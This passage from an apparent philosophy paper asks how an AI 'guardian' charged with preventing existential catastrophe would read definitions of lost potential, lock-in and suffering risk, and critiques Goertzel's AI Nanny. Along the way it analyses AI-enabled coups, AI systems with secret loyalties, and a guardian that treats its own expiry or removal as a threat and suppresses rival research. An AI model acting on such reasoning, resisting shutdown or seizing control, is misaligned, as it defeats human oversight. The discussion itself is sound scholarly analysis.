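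In practice, an event will often be involved. Greaves allows that an event could be an existential catastrophe if it made space settlement very much less likely, and a treaty or the closure of the last space programme might do that. The guardian would also need a rule for separating one event from another. Suppose that governments make 100 small decisions, each of which removes 2% of the expected value that remains. Together they leave

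0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or 13% of the original value. No single decision comes near the threshold, but the whole series destroys 87%. If each decision is a separate event, the guardian must allow them all. If the series is one event, the guardian must step in early, while each decision still looks trivial.

### Opposite orders from the same mandate

None of these refinements determines which futures are good. Bostrom acknowledges this problem in his 2002 paper when he discusses shrieks, scenarios in which humanity achieves only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. He writes that we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks unless we know what is desirable, though he thinks some would qualify on most reasonable interpretations. For example, a human mind transferred to a computer might make itself vastly more intelligent, take over the world and rearrange it to suit its selfish preferences.

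Other cases are much less clear, such as how quickly humanity should develop. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom considers the view that a desirable posthuman world would contain as many as possible of the people now alive. If so, even a smooth transition to posthumanity 80 years from now would be a major existential risk, because nearly everyone alive today would die before then. He leaves the question open. In the 2013 paper, he calls a delay of several million years "brief", because he judges the outcome by how efficiently humanity eventually uses its resources. A guardian would have to speed up research under the 2002 suggestion, but under the 2013 view it should slow research down if that made the transition even slightly safer.

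Suppose Anna and Ben both support a mandate based on the potential reading. Anna believes that if we never become posthuman, we will have wasted almost everything we could have had. Ben believes that an unaltered human population living sustainably on Earth for a billion years would be a success, and that becoming posthuman would destroy what makes us worth preserving. The world's governments are about to sign an irrevocable treaty against altering human nature. If the guardian interprets the mandate as Anna does, it must stop the treaty. Under Ben's interpretation, it must not interfere with the treaty, and it would have to monitor every laboratory that might make posthumans if the treaty failed.

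In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) argues that no facts could settle a dispute over what humanity's potential is. Transhumanists associate it with becoming posthuman and with ever-increasing productivity and growth, whereas an anarcho-primitivist might think we would reach it by returning to hunting and gathering. Torres also objects to the word "permanent", because it excludes a disaster that cripples civilisation for billions of years if humanity eventually recovers.

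Torres suggests defining the group at risk as our current population or any future population that we care about. A guardian using this definition would allow humanity to evolve into a wiser species, but would not allow machines to exterminate us, even if their society then prospered. But Anna and Ben care about different future populations, so the guardian would still have to decide who "we" are.

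Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise existential risk studies on both political and philosophical grounds. They say the field has been dominated by a "techno-utopian approach", which uses utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions to define existential risk as the loss of very large amounts of value. (Longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future.) Most people do not hold these values, and Cremer and Kemp consider it undemocratic to build them into the central concept of a field about humanity as a whole. Knowt's *Lecture 14 & 15, February 19th & 24th*, a set of student notes on their work, quotes an example much like Ben's ideal: under the techno-utopian definition, a sustainable and equitable future that lasts a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction through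 nuclear war.

In the field's defence, a small group of researchers can study what matters to them without stopping others from studying something else. This defence does not apply to a guardian, which would enforce its interpretation on everyone.

Bostrom argues that concern about existential catastrophe does not depend on utilitarianism. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. We might also have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us, or a majority of the world's people might, after informed deliberation, favour reducing existential risk. These arguments give Anna and Ben a common reason to prevent extinction. They do much less to settle the dispute over the treaty, because each can claim to be protecting the shared project from the other.

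### How many futures would count as failures

Even if everyone agreed on what was valuable, most futures might still fall far short of the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has at least 50% of the value of the best feasible future, and "near-best" if it has at least 90%. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live almost as they like, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise with very little animal suffering. They argue that even this future might lose most of the available value.

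A society could lose potential through mistakes that none of its inhabitants noticed. People might own digital minds that deserved rights. Or they might give digital minds full voting rights and lose control of society to them, which would be a disaster if something about human values is distinctively important. On some moral views, value rises in proportion to resources. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would then achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible, because some 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill find some views on which great futures are easy to achieve, but consider them implausible.

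They illustrate the problem with a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A low score on any one factor makes the whole product low. With five factors, the average value is about 0.031. A future better than 75% of the alternatives has a value of 0.034, and one better than 99.9% has a value of 0.48.

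The choice of how to measure potential matters a great deal here. The future worth 0.034 has 93% less value than the one worth 0.48, so a guardian that measured potential by the best feasible future would count it as a catastrophe. Measured against the expected value of 0.031, it is a slight improvement. The expected-value definition is still demanding, because a few very valuable futures raise the average. In the same model, about 60% of futures are worth less than half the average, and about 32% are worth less than a tenth of it. If settling into a future counts as an event, a guardian would have to prevent about 60% of possible futures with α at 50%, and about 32% with α at 90%.

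These figures come from a toy model and depend heavily on its assumptions. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures of negative value. Including them would lower the average, so some mediocre futures would no longer count as catastrophes. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best could still be far better than the world today. Its inhabitants would have good reason to resent an AI that had tried to prevent it.

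Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds that a small target is not necessarily hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers design them. People might likewise reach a great future by aiming for it. But if the guardian had to make sure that they did, it would be taking over the design of that future from them.

The threshold would matter less if nearly every future were either extremely good or almost worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that such a split would justify an exclusive focus on existential risk, but rejects the idea that futures divide this way. If the value of futures is spread more evenly, any threshold will separate some futures that are almost equally good. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar point about their own 50% line, noting that moving from 45% to 55% of the best feasible value is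 worth no more than moving from 10% to 20%.

### Avoiding or postponing the judgement

One remedy is for the mandate to describe the forbidden events in factual terms, without words such as "desirable". *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), a paper on population ethics, defines an existential catastrophe, for the purposes of its argument, as any near-future event that would drastically reduce the future population of human-originating civilisation. Anna and Ben could agree on whether an event met this definition. But a guardian that used it would ignore a dictatorship with a growing population, and might have to stop a free society from choosing to have far fewer children. It would also have to prevent Ben's ideal if space settlement would otherwise produce a much larger population.

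Extinction is the only purely descriptive definition Greaves examines, and it is too narrow for her purposes. She allows that more descriptive wording can help focus attention on the cases that matter. For instance, requiring a loss to be permanent excludes an immense but brief episode of suffering. But such wording reflects its author's beliefs about which cases are important, which others may not share. The author may also fail to imagine some disaster that the evaluative wording would have covered.

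A descriptive definition based on power would be more promising. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a permanent disempowerment that includes losing the mechanisms that could restore humanity's influence. The guardian would have to judge how much influence people need to keep, but not what they ought to do with it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* separates this description from its evaluation. It treats the claim that permanently disempowering nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe as a further premise, which a reader could reject while agreeing that the disempowerment had happened.

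The other remedy is to postpone the value judgement. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom imagines a completely reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any wish for its future. Even if everybody agreed on the wish, we might choose a future that looked ideal at the time but was dismally flawed. Since we may be badly confused about what is valuable, he recommends preserving and improving our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. MacAskill has a similar aim, which he calls "viatopia". *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* describes this as a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future.

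This would give the guardian a single answer for Anna and Ben. The guardian would stop governments from making the treaty irrevocable and stop anyone from irreversibly altering the whole species. It would let governments ban alterations to human nature for 50 years and then vote again. It would not need to know whether Anna or Ben was right, and its scope of action would be much smaller than if it had to bring about either ideal.

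But keeping options open is not completely neutral. Bostrom wants humanity to gain far greater technological capabilities, which Ben may regard as a threat, and to avoid corrupting its values. The guardian would need some idea of what better values look like in order to recognise corruption. Delay also closes options for people who will die before the next vote. Some options exclude each other, since humanity cannot both settle a galaxy and leave it untouched. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, on certain environmentalist views, the best outcome might be to keep most of the accessible universe as an eternal nature preserve.

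A guardian that protected every option equally would also have to resist permanent changes that almost everyone welcomes. Making slavery impossible forever, for example, would close an option that people have now. The guardian could allow this only if its mandate specified which options were worth keeping, and Anna and Ben would have to agree on that list before anyone switched the guardian on.

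## Dystopian lock-in, and whether the guardian is itself a case of it

An unrepealable ban on slavery would be a lock-in just as a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow would be, so permanence alone does not make an arrangement bad. On the potential reading, a guardian has to identify arrangements that are both permanent and disastrous, preferably before they become permanent.

Ord defines lock-in as the state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future have become almost impossible for anyone to change. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines it by predictability. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a given time if its outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. The definitions can disagree about a ruler that could change course but never will. Suppose an AI enforces a religious creed that it could drop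 but has no inclination to. Under Ord's definition, whether the creed is locked in depends on whether a power the AI will never use makes change possible. Under the other definition the creed is locked in, because a well-informed observer could predict that the AI will keep it.

Finnveden and colleagues concede that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix society's values from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and would still listen to objections. A guardian would need to make that distinction before intervening.

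A regime's cruelty is a poor predictor of how long it will last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for all its brutality, lasted 12 years. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) writes that over 100 million civilians died at the hands of the brutal governments of the twentieth century, but argues that those governments needed only a small fraction of that brutality to keep power. The rest, he argues, served mainly to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. A regime that only needed its subjects to be harmless could do without most of it.

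### What has ended regimes so far

In a 2005 Econlib post, Caplan calls succession the key to a totalitarian regime's longevity. The regime has to keep its future leaders loyal, but while free countries exist it must also expose them to demoralising influences from abroad, or fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it would not face this dilemma. Caplan therefore thinks the great dangers are any technology that helps to solve the succession problem and political movement towards world government.

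He later guessed, in Econlib (2008), that there is a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. The chance of a permanent one must be lower, because this estimate includes regimes that eventually fall, after which humanity might recover.

Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have brought down or transformed governments and explain how each might stop doing so. Much of their argument depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

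| Source of change | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Germany's defeat in the Second World War | A world government |
| Ageing and death | Changes of ideology after successions in the Soviet Union and China | Longer human lives, or AI systems that never age |
| Technology that favours new values | The printing press and the spread of Protestantism | Technological maturity, or one group's overwhelming dominance |
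| Internal rebellion | Soldiers who launch a coup or decline to stop one | Automated armies and police |

Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. That is much less than Caplan's emphasis on succession would suggest. But the figure comes from a world in which dictators also face invasions and coups. If a regime had eliminated those threats, the leader's death might be the main one left, and ending ageing would matter far more.

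An AGI could also preserve a regime's purposes more faithfully than human heirs do. The regime could store its values as digital minds copied across many sites, with error correction for random damage. Whenever officials disagreed about what the founders wanted, they could start up an untouched copy and ask it. The regime could reset its working systems often and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. If an argument kept changing the systems' minds, the regime could stop anyone from pursuing it, or halt philosophy altogether.

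These arguments concern feasibility, and Finnveden and colleagues say little about likelihood. They also admit that they cannot rule out every way an AI's values might drift. They are most confident that a regime could last for millions of years on Earth, since it could simply stagnate. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, judges such outcomes not particularly likely, because a regime would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance at home and abroad.

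Cost would be an obstacle at first. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, having one AI watch each person around the clock would cost $87,600 per person a year, or about $700 trillion worldwide, several times the world's annual output. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the cost would fall to about $88 per person, less than Bostrom's estimate for a system with human reviewers.

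The regime must also gain power. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom imagined a small group that controlled the first superintelligence, chose its goals and used it to form a world government. *Here Are The Pathways*, a more recent post on the forum LessWrong, describes how such a coup might happen through AI systems with secret loyalties, systems openly loyal to one leader, stronger surveillance, or systems that developers successfully align with bad values. It credits the idea of secret loyalties to 2025 work by Davidson and colleagues, and proposes audits to catch AI systems with hidden objectives. It also describes the threat as newly formulated, with little empirical work behind it, so there is not yet much evidence about how well such audits would work.

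### The dictatorship case

Only the potential reading covers the dictatorship in the test cases. To apply it, the guardian must know whether the government still depends on soldiers who could refuse an order, whether the leader has an heir who might reform the regime, whether any independent state remains, and who can give orders to the AI systems. To find out, it would have to audit military software, follow power struggles inside ruling parties, and track who controls the AI companies.

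Most of what the guardian found would be precursors to lock-in. A democracy might automate its army to spare its soldiers' lives, and a dictator might do so to get rid of soldiers who could mutiny. The danger may also have no clear starting point, because each step towards it might look like ordinary prudence. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant group could first invest in a few decades of stability, then extend this to a few centuries, and so on.

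Suppose 41 governments automate their armies during a century, and one of them would go on to rule the world permanently. If the guardian always recognises that one but misjudges 10% of the other 40, it will flag five governments, four of them wrongly. A false alarm here could lead the guardian to overthrow a government, whereas in the pathogen case it could close a laboratory.

A guardian that was certain to remain stronger than any regime could wait for better evidence. It could let the takeover happen, watch for 20 years, and remove the regime if it still showed no sign of falling. This would be a success on the potential reading, since humanity would recover, but the people who lived under the regime would go through 20 years of dictatorship, perhaps followed by a war. The guardian would also have to prevent the regime from developing an AI that could resist the guardian, so even the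 patient policy involves early interference.

As with irrecoverable collapse, the mandate would have to judge permanence by what would happen if the guardian did nothing.

### When only the inner core knows

In Secret lock-in, only the inner core knows that its AI has made the regime permanent. The evidence available to everyone else suggests that the regime could still fall, and Greaves allows that people might reasonably keep their faith in the resistance until humanity ends.

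Suppose that a free future is worth 100, life under the permanent regime 1 and extinction 0, and that the expected value was 60 before the takeover. If public evidence gives the resistance a 50% chance, the expected value afterwards is

(0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 1) = 50.5

This is a loss of 16%, too small to count as an existential catastrophe even if the threshold is 50%. Given the inner core's evidence, the expected value is 1, a loss of 98%. A guardian that knew only what the public knew would leave the regime in place.

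Greaves considers a definition that avoids this dependence on evidence. It uses objective chances, of the kind that a good theory of politics might assign to a war or a revolt. An existential catastrophe occurs between two dates if the expected value calculated from those chances falls by a large fraction. The takeover then counts as a catastrophe whether or not anyone knows that it is permanent. But it is hard to say which theory should supply the chances, since psychology, social science and chemistry describe the world at different levels. The definition also doesn't help the guardian find out what the chances are. The guardian would still need access to the regime's computers and private conversations. Because it could not tell in advance which governments had such a secret, it would need the same access to all of them.

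Full access might not be enough to detect lock-in. The inner core could be wrong about its own AI, whose values might drift after a few centuries. An elected government might not know that the systems running its army secretly serve one general. A rival could also plant false evidence of lock-in on a harmless government's computers so that the guardian would remove that government.

### Whether surveillance breeds tyranny

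A would-be world dictator would also want access to every government's secrets. In Econlib, Caplan argues that turning to world government to handle global catastrophic risks could easily prepare the way for totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat. 80,000 Hours accepts that the world may need monitoring and enforcement to stop the misuse of powerful technologies, but warns that totalitarians could capture the institutions responsible.

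Finnveden and colleagues observe, for a different purpose, that a permanent regime might need extensive surveillance to prevent attacks that could destroy the world, but so would any other civilisation that wanted to survive them. This strengthens the worry, because a system built to stop engineered pathogens would already supply much of what a permanent regime requires.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that surveillance might even fail to prevent the attacks it is meant to stop. He is criticising Bostrom's proposal for preventive policing against the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilisation whatever the penalty. Ćirković believes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of these people. Stronger surveillance could bring creeping totalitarianism, which would create more attackers and so a demand for still more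 surveillance. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

A novel is weak evidence for how large the effect is, and the effect would have to be large. If surveillance multiplies the number of attackers by g and stops a fraction c of them, more attackers get through than before only if

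g × (1 − c) > 1

If there were 8,000 potential attackers, a system that tripled their number but stopped 99% of them would let 240 through. If it stopped only half, it would let 12,000 through, more than the original 8,000. Ćirković's argument is therefore stronger against clumsy human policing than against a superintelligent guardian.

Ćirković grants that in a sufficiently unlucky world something like Bostrom's surveillance scheme might be necessary, and that totalitarian governments might be the best at preventing disasters caused by many people's small harmful actions. But he would first try deradicalisation and a map of possible technologies that showed which lines of research lead to danger. A good map would also let the guardian ignore most laboratories.

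The dispute depends largely on how likely catastrophe is without surveillance and how likely someone is to capture the system. An AI guardian makes capture less likely in one respect, because it has no police chief who might seize power, but whoever writes its goals has more power than any police chief.

### Applying the definition to the guardian

On the potential reading, there is an argument that the guardian may have to count itself among the things it exists to prevent:

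- The guardian must block any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.
- A power that can block every such lock-in is one that nobody can easily remove.
- A power that nobody can remove, and that rules out some futures, may itself cause a permanent and drastic loss of potential.

So the guardian may have to block itself.

If existential catastrophe means only extinction or collapse, a guardian could confine humanity to its present condition forever without violating its mandate. If it means the permanent loss of humanity's potential, that confinement would count as a catastrophe, because the definition applies whether the cause is an asteroid or the guardian itself. A clause could exempt the guardian's own actions, but it would free the most powerful agent in the world from the rule that binds everyone else.

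The guardian would be hard to remove by force. If a rebel army could switch it off, so could an aspiring dictator. But Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions that are stable against everything except certain approved sources of change, such as democratic votes. A guardian could defeat every coup and still obey a referendum. It would then have to make sure nobody rigged the referendum, so it would be judging the fairness of a vote on its own removal.

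Even a guardian that accepted votes would fix something about the future. If there is some constant yearly chance of entering a stable state, society will eventually enter one. Finnveden and colleagues infer that harmful stable states can become permanently improbable only if some stabilisation has already happened. A guardian that reliably prevents every bad lock-in forever has therefore locked in at least their absence.

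This need not be a loss of potential, because not every lock-in is a bad one. Whether it is depends on which futures the guardian rules out and how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose that without a guardian there is a 60% chance of a free future worth 100 and a 40% chance of a permanent dictatorship worth 10. The expected value is 64. A guardian would prevent the dictatorship, but its supervision would reduce the value of a free future to 95. If p is the chance that an error in its mandate leaves humanity in a permanent stagnation worth 10, the expected value with the guardian is

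95(1 − p) + 10p = 95 − 85p

When p is 10%, this comes to 86.5, and the guardian is well worth having. Once p exceeds about 36%, people would be better off without it. Switching it on would destroy more than half of the expected value, and so count as an existential catastrophe with the threshold at 50%, only if p exceeds about 74%. Between about 36% and 74%, building the guardian is a bad mistake that does not count as a catastrophe under the mandate.

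The result depends heavily on how likely the danger is that the guardian is supposed to remove. If the chance of a permanent dictatorship is 5%, which is more than Caplan's guess implies, the expected value without a guardian is 95.5. A guardian that reduces the value of a free future by 5% then does slight harm, even if its mandate contains no error.

The argument therefore shows that a guardian needs an estimate of its own p, not that every guardian must shut itself down. That estimate is hard for the guardian to make. If the mandate misdescribes what humanity could become, a guardian that judges by the mandate will not detect the loss, whereas the rulers in Secret lock-in know what they have done.

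Shutting down could also be the wrong response to an error. After a century under a guardian, people might have abandoned their own defences and lost the skills to rebuild them. The guardian could then correctly conclude that its departure would expose them to extinction or a new tyranny, because its presence had made them dependent on it.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The best-known design of this kind comes from Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*. He proposes an AI about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with connections to worldwide surveillance systems and control over a massive contingent of robots. It would protect humanity while people worked out how to create a far more intelligent AI safely. Its goals would include:

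- strong inhibitions against changing its own goals or rapidly changing its intelligence
- a mandate to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful goods
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its other goals
- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance
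- a mandate to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misinterpreted its goals

The Nanny does more than a threat-blocking mandate would allow, since it also cures diseases and supplies goods. Goertzel defends it by arguing that nobody can halt technological progress, that small groups will be able to do ever more damage, and that humans will become less and less able to monitor them. He also believes that a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that reliably brings about a good future. But according to a LessWrong entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggest that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems as building that AI.

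If the Nanny halted technological development for good, humanity could still survive without civilisation collapsing, and people might be healthy and rich. The Nanny would have fulfilled its mandate if existential catastrophe meant only extinction or collapse. Under Bostrom's 2013 classification, the result would still be permanent stagnation, because humanity would never reach technological maturity. The outcome would resemble an example in his 2002 paper, in which a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world and uses surveillance or mind control to keep its government stable.

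Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, associate the Nanny with a future they consider acceptable. In this future, which they label "Better now", civilisation continues in almost its present form, with less disease and crime. They remark that realising little of humanity's potential is not the same as extinction.

Goertzel assumes that a permanent or very long restraint on technology is undesirable, and he includes the 200-year limit to prevent one. But other goals on his list could defeat the limit. The successor must be more intelligent than the Nanny, which makes it a technology that could threaten the Nanny's goals, so the Nanny has a reason to suppress the research that would produce it. And after two comfortable centuries, a strong majority of people might oppose giving the world to an unfamiliar superintelligence.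 The Nanny's inhibition against unpopular actions would then impede the handover.

Goertzel also considers what should happen if the 200 years pass and nobody has solved the problem. One obvious possibility, he suggests, is to launch the Nanny again for another couple of hundred years. If each term had a 20% chance of producing a safe successor, the chance that the Nanny would still be in charge after ten terms, or 2,000 years, is

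0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

If the Nanny's caution prevented the necessary research, the chance of success in each term could be close to zero, and a temporary arrangement would become permanent through repeated renewals.

Goertzel responds to the worry that power will corrupt the Nanny by arguing that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that nothing would make a well-designed AI greedy. That is a fair answer to the worry about greed, but a Nanny could lock in an error without being greedy. He admits that specifying its goals precisely is a tough problem with no perfect solution, and that the Nanny might misinterpret even the instruction to be open-minded. He says only "Oops" about the scenario in which someone discovers a fatal flaw just after the launch, when it is too late to undo the mistake.

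The developers could also build in a secret override that made the Nanny obey them alone, which is an early version of the secret-loyalty problem. Goertzel thinks they would have reason not to, because anyone who suspected an override existed might torture them for the password. He recommends an open, international and democratic project to reduce the risk.

### Expiry dates, handovers and background rules

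A fixed expiry date limits how long an error can last, but the protection ends on the same date. Anyone planning a permanent dictatorship could prepare in secret and wait. A guardian that followed maxipok on the potential reading would therefore treat its own expiry as a threat. The date would have to bind the guardian regardless of its calculations, as Goertzel's inhibitions are supposed to.

The mandate could instead end when certain conditions hold, for instance when people have defences that work without the guardian. Someone must then judge whether the conditions hold. If the guardian is the judge, its concern for safety gives it a reason to keep finding fault with the defences. If a human council is the judge, an aspiring dictator needs only to control the council to decide when the mandate ends.

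The effect of a handover depends on who receives the power. Goertzel's Nanny gives it to another AI, and an error in that AI's goals could be just as permanent. Returning power to human governments would leave more futures open, including those the guardian was built to prevent. The guardian could reduce that danger by returning its powers in stages on a trial basis and taking them back if a trial went badly, but it would remain the highest authority throughout the trial.

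The remaining reply is to limit the guardian to controlling a few background conditions, like the singleton Bostrom imagines, which its inhabitants would hardly notice. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant institution might stay in power by controlling only military capabilities, escape from its territory and possibly the spread of some ideas. If its AI systems were loyal enough, it would have little need to control ideas, and people could argue, vote, worship and trade as they liked.

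Some of these background conditions could still close off very large parts of the future. An AI may have difficulty supervising a much more capable one, so the institution might have to prohibit any AI better than its own. If the guardian did the same and never improved itself, it would permanently limit how far technology could advance. The institution might also have to prevent unauthorised space travel, since settlers beyond its reach could build a rival power. On the potential reading, a permanent ban on leaving the Earth could itself be an existential catastrophe. The guardian could allow settlement under its supervision, but its authority and any error in its mandate would then extend to every planet people settled.

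## Suffering risks and what a guardian would have to inspect

A guardian could supervise every settlement in space and keep humanity free, rich and expanding, yet still overlook one settlement running vast numbers of digital minds in agony. Whether it has to look for these minds depends on whether such suffering counts as an existential catastrophe.

### Three definitions

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, defines suffering risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to the future suffering that we expect and could influence. Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) instead uses the past as its baseline, requiring severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on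 Earth so far. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) uses nearly the same wording but leaves out "severe". His *A typology of s-risks* (2018) uses the present as its baseline and requires suffering several orders of magnitude beyond the current level, so factory farming is too small to qualify.

These benchmarks can give different results. A year of suffering at 1,000 times today's level would pass a test based on the present but fail one based on the past, because it equals only 1,000 years of suffering at today's rate, and animals have been suffering for hundreds of millions of years. Under the 2016 definition, the result depends on the guardian's forecast. An event that adds 100 units of suffering is significant if the guardian otherwise expects 200, but not if it expects 100,000, so a more pessimistic guardian would have fewer events to prevent.

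None of the definitions weighs suffering against happiness. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones, which they count as a suffering risk. Sotala and Gloor bring happiness in only when they grade the outcomes:

- Astronomical suffering outcome: at some point in time, a fraction of the population suffers so badly that the total overwhelms all the suffering in Earth's history.
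- Net suffering outcome: at some point in time, more people have lives filled mostly with suffering than have lives filled mostly with happiness.
- Pan-generational net suffering outcome: the same is true of all the people who will ever live.

Without the word "severe", the definition could cover very mild suffering. In *Review of the book*, which discusses Baumann's later *Avoiding the Worst*, Rozas (2023) imagines a civilisation spread across the universe whose members all have wonderful lives except for a few minutes of a very mild unpleasant sensation. With enough people, those minutes add up to an astronomical total, so a guardian that counted total suffering would have to treat this civilisation as a disaster. It could instead count average well-being, or the number of lives in which the bad outweighs the good, but Rozas thinks every option has unpalatable implications. For instance,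 the 10²⁵ unhappy beings would hardly change the average.

### Incidental, agential and natural risks

Baumann classifies suffering risks by how they arise. Incidental ones are by-products of something else people want. Animals evolved to feel pain, which suggests that negative signals may make learning more efficient, so a company might build artificial workers that learn by suffering. Researchers might experiment on simulated minds, and players might enjoy violent games whose characters can feel. To find these cases, a guardian would have to examine ordinary industry, science and entertainment, where nobody intends harm.

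Agential risks arise when someone intends harm, whether out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or to carry out a threat made in a war. Baumann considers cruel or psychopathic people in power an important aggravating factor, so the guardian might have to assess leaders' personalities as well as their plans.

Natural risks involve no powerful agent. The main example is wild animals suffering from hunger, disease and predation on many planets. Baumann worries less about these risks, because nothing we have observed suggests that such suffering is common in the universe. If people took wildlife to other planets, however, the suffering would count as incidental. Under the potential reading, a guardian may have to keep space settlement possible, and a clause against suffering would then require it to vet the animals that settlers brought.

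### Does suffering curtail potential?

Writers disagree about whether suffering risks are a kind of existential risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats them as a special class of existential risk. Max Daniel's talk *S-risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017) does too, but allows for exceptions, depending on what counts as curtailing potential. Baumann describes two views. On one, a civilisation could contain astronomical suffering and still realise its potential. On the other, "potential" means the potential for a utopia without suffering, so every suffering risk is an existential risk by definition. To choose between these views, a guardian would have to decide what a good future is.

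The easiest case is a world in which most people live in hellish conditions forever. This is a permanent and drastic loss on almost any view of what is valuable, so the potential reading covers it. But the reading does not distinguish it from extinction. Suppose that a good future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a permanent hell −1,000. One policy carries a 2% risk of extinction and another a 1% risk of hell. The expected values are

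(0.98 × 100) + (0.02 × 0) = 98

(0.99 × 100) − (0.01 × 1,000) = 89

A guardian following maxipok would choose the second policy because it has the lower probability of catastrophe. Sotala and Gloor stress that existential catastrophes include futures of negative value as well as empty ones, but they do not reject maxipok. They also defend maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case, against Bostrom's objection that it implies we should party as if extinction were certain. They reply that if the worst case is hell, maximin implies we should prevent it.

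The 10²⁵ unhappy beings are a harder case. They would outnumber the people now alive by more than a million billion to one, but if each unhappy life cancels one happy life, they reduce the value of the future by only one part in ten billion. For the loss to reach 50%, each unhappy life would have to outweigh five billion happy ones. Althaus and Gloor accept that this is not an existential risk, except in the weak sense that the future would have been better if those beings had been happy too.

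The potential reading could even give a guardian a reason to permit suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for each second that settling space is delayed. An AI that took this figure literally might send out robots controlled by suffering subroutines (parts of a larger system that can themselves suffer) if designing painless ones would take longer.

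Duration creates a separate gap, which Greaves illustrates with a case called Short-lived astronomical suffering. At some point this century, an enormously powerful sadist creates vast numbers of people and has them tortured all their lives. His victims outnumber all the people expected to live from 2200 onwards. They leave no descendants, the sadist eventually dies, and from 2200 life goes on as before.

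Suppose the future after 2200 is worth 100 and the torture −100. The total is then 0, the same as if humanity had gone extinct, so the event is an existential catastrophe on the expected-value definition. Whether the loss is permanent depends on when one starts counting. The total counted from the 2020s stays at 0 forever, but if one counts only what still lies ahead, nothing is missing after 2200. Greaves suggests that requiring permanence in this second sense may be a useful way to exclude the case, since it is unrealistic and the cases of real concern last.

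That is reasonable for researchers choosing what to study, but riskier for a mandate. Bostrom's definition already requires permanence, so a guardian using it would have to leave the sadist alone even if it discovered his plan. If his victims outnumbered all the happy people who ever lived, the episode would be a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the worst of Sotala and Gloor's grades.

| Outcome | Covered by "permanent and drastic" loss of potential? |
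|---|---|
| Most people live in hellish conditions forever | Yes |
| Most people are miserable for some centuries, then humanity recovers | No, the loss is temporary |
| 10²⁵ beings suffer among 10³⁵ happy ones | Only if suffering has enormous weight |
| Short-lived astronomical suffering | No, the loss is temporary |

So the phrase covers suffering that ruins the whole future, but suffering that is brief or exists alongside much greater happiness needs a separate clause.

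### The hidden computations

In the test case, someone secretly runs enormous numbers of digital minds in misery while everyone else flourishes. This is not an existential catastrophe under the extinction or collapse readings. It probably isn't one under the potential reading either, unless the minds are so numerous that their misery outweighs the flourishing. Suppose, then, that the mandate has a clause against astronomical suffering.

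The instruction to leave everything else alone makes such suffering more likely. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI that gives every living person control of a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. They think this would practically guarantee that some owners would use their territory for widespread cruelty. They also cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, which is the number of unhappy beings in the 2016 example, so a guardian that inspected every solar system except one could miss the whole catastrophe.

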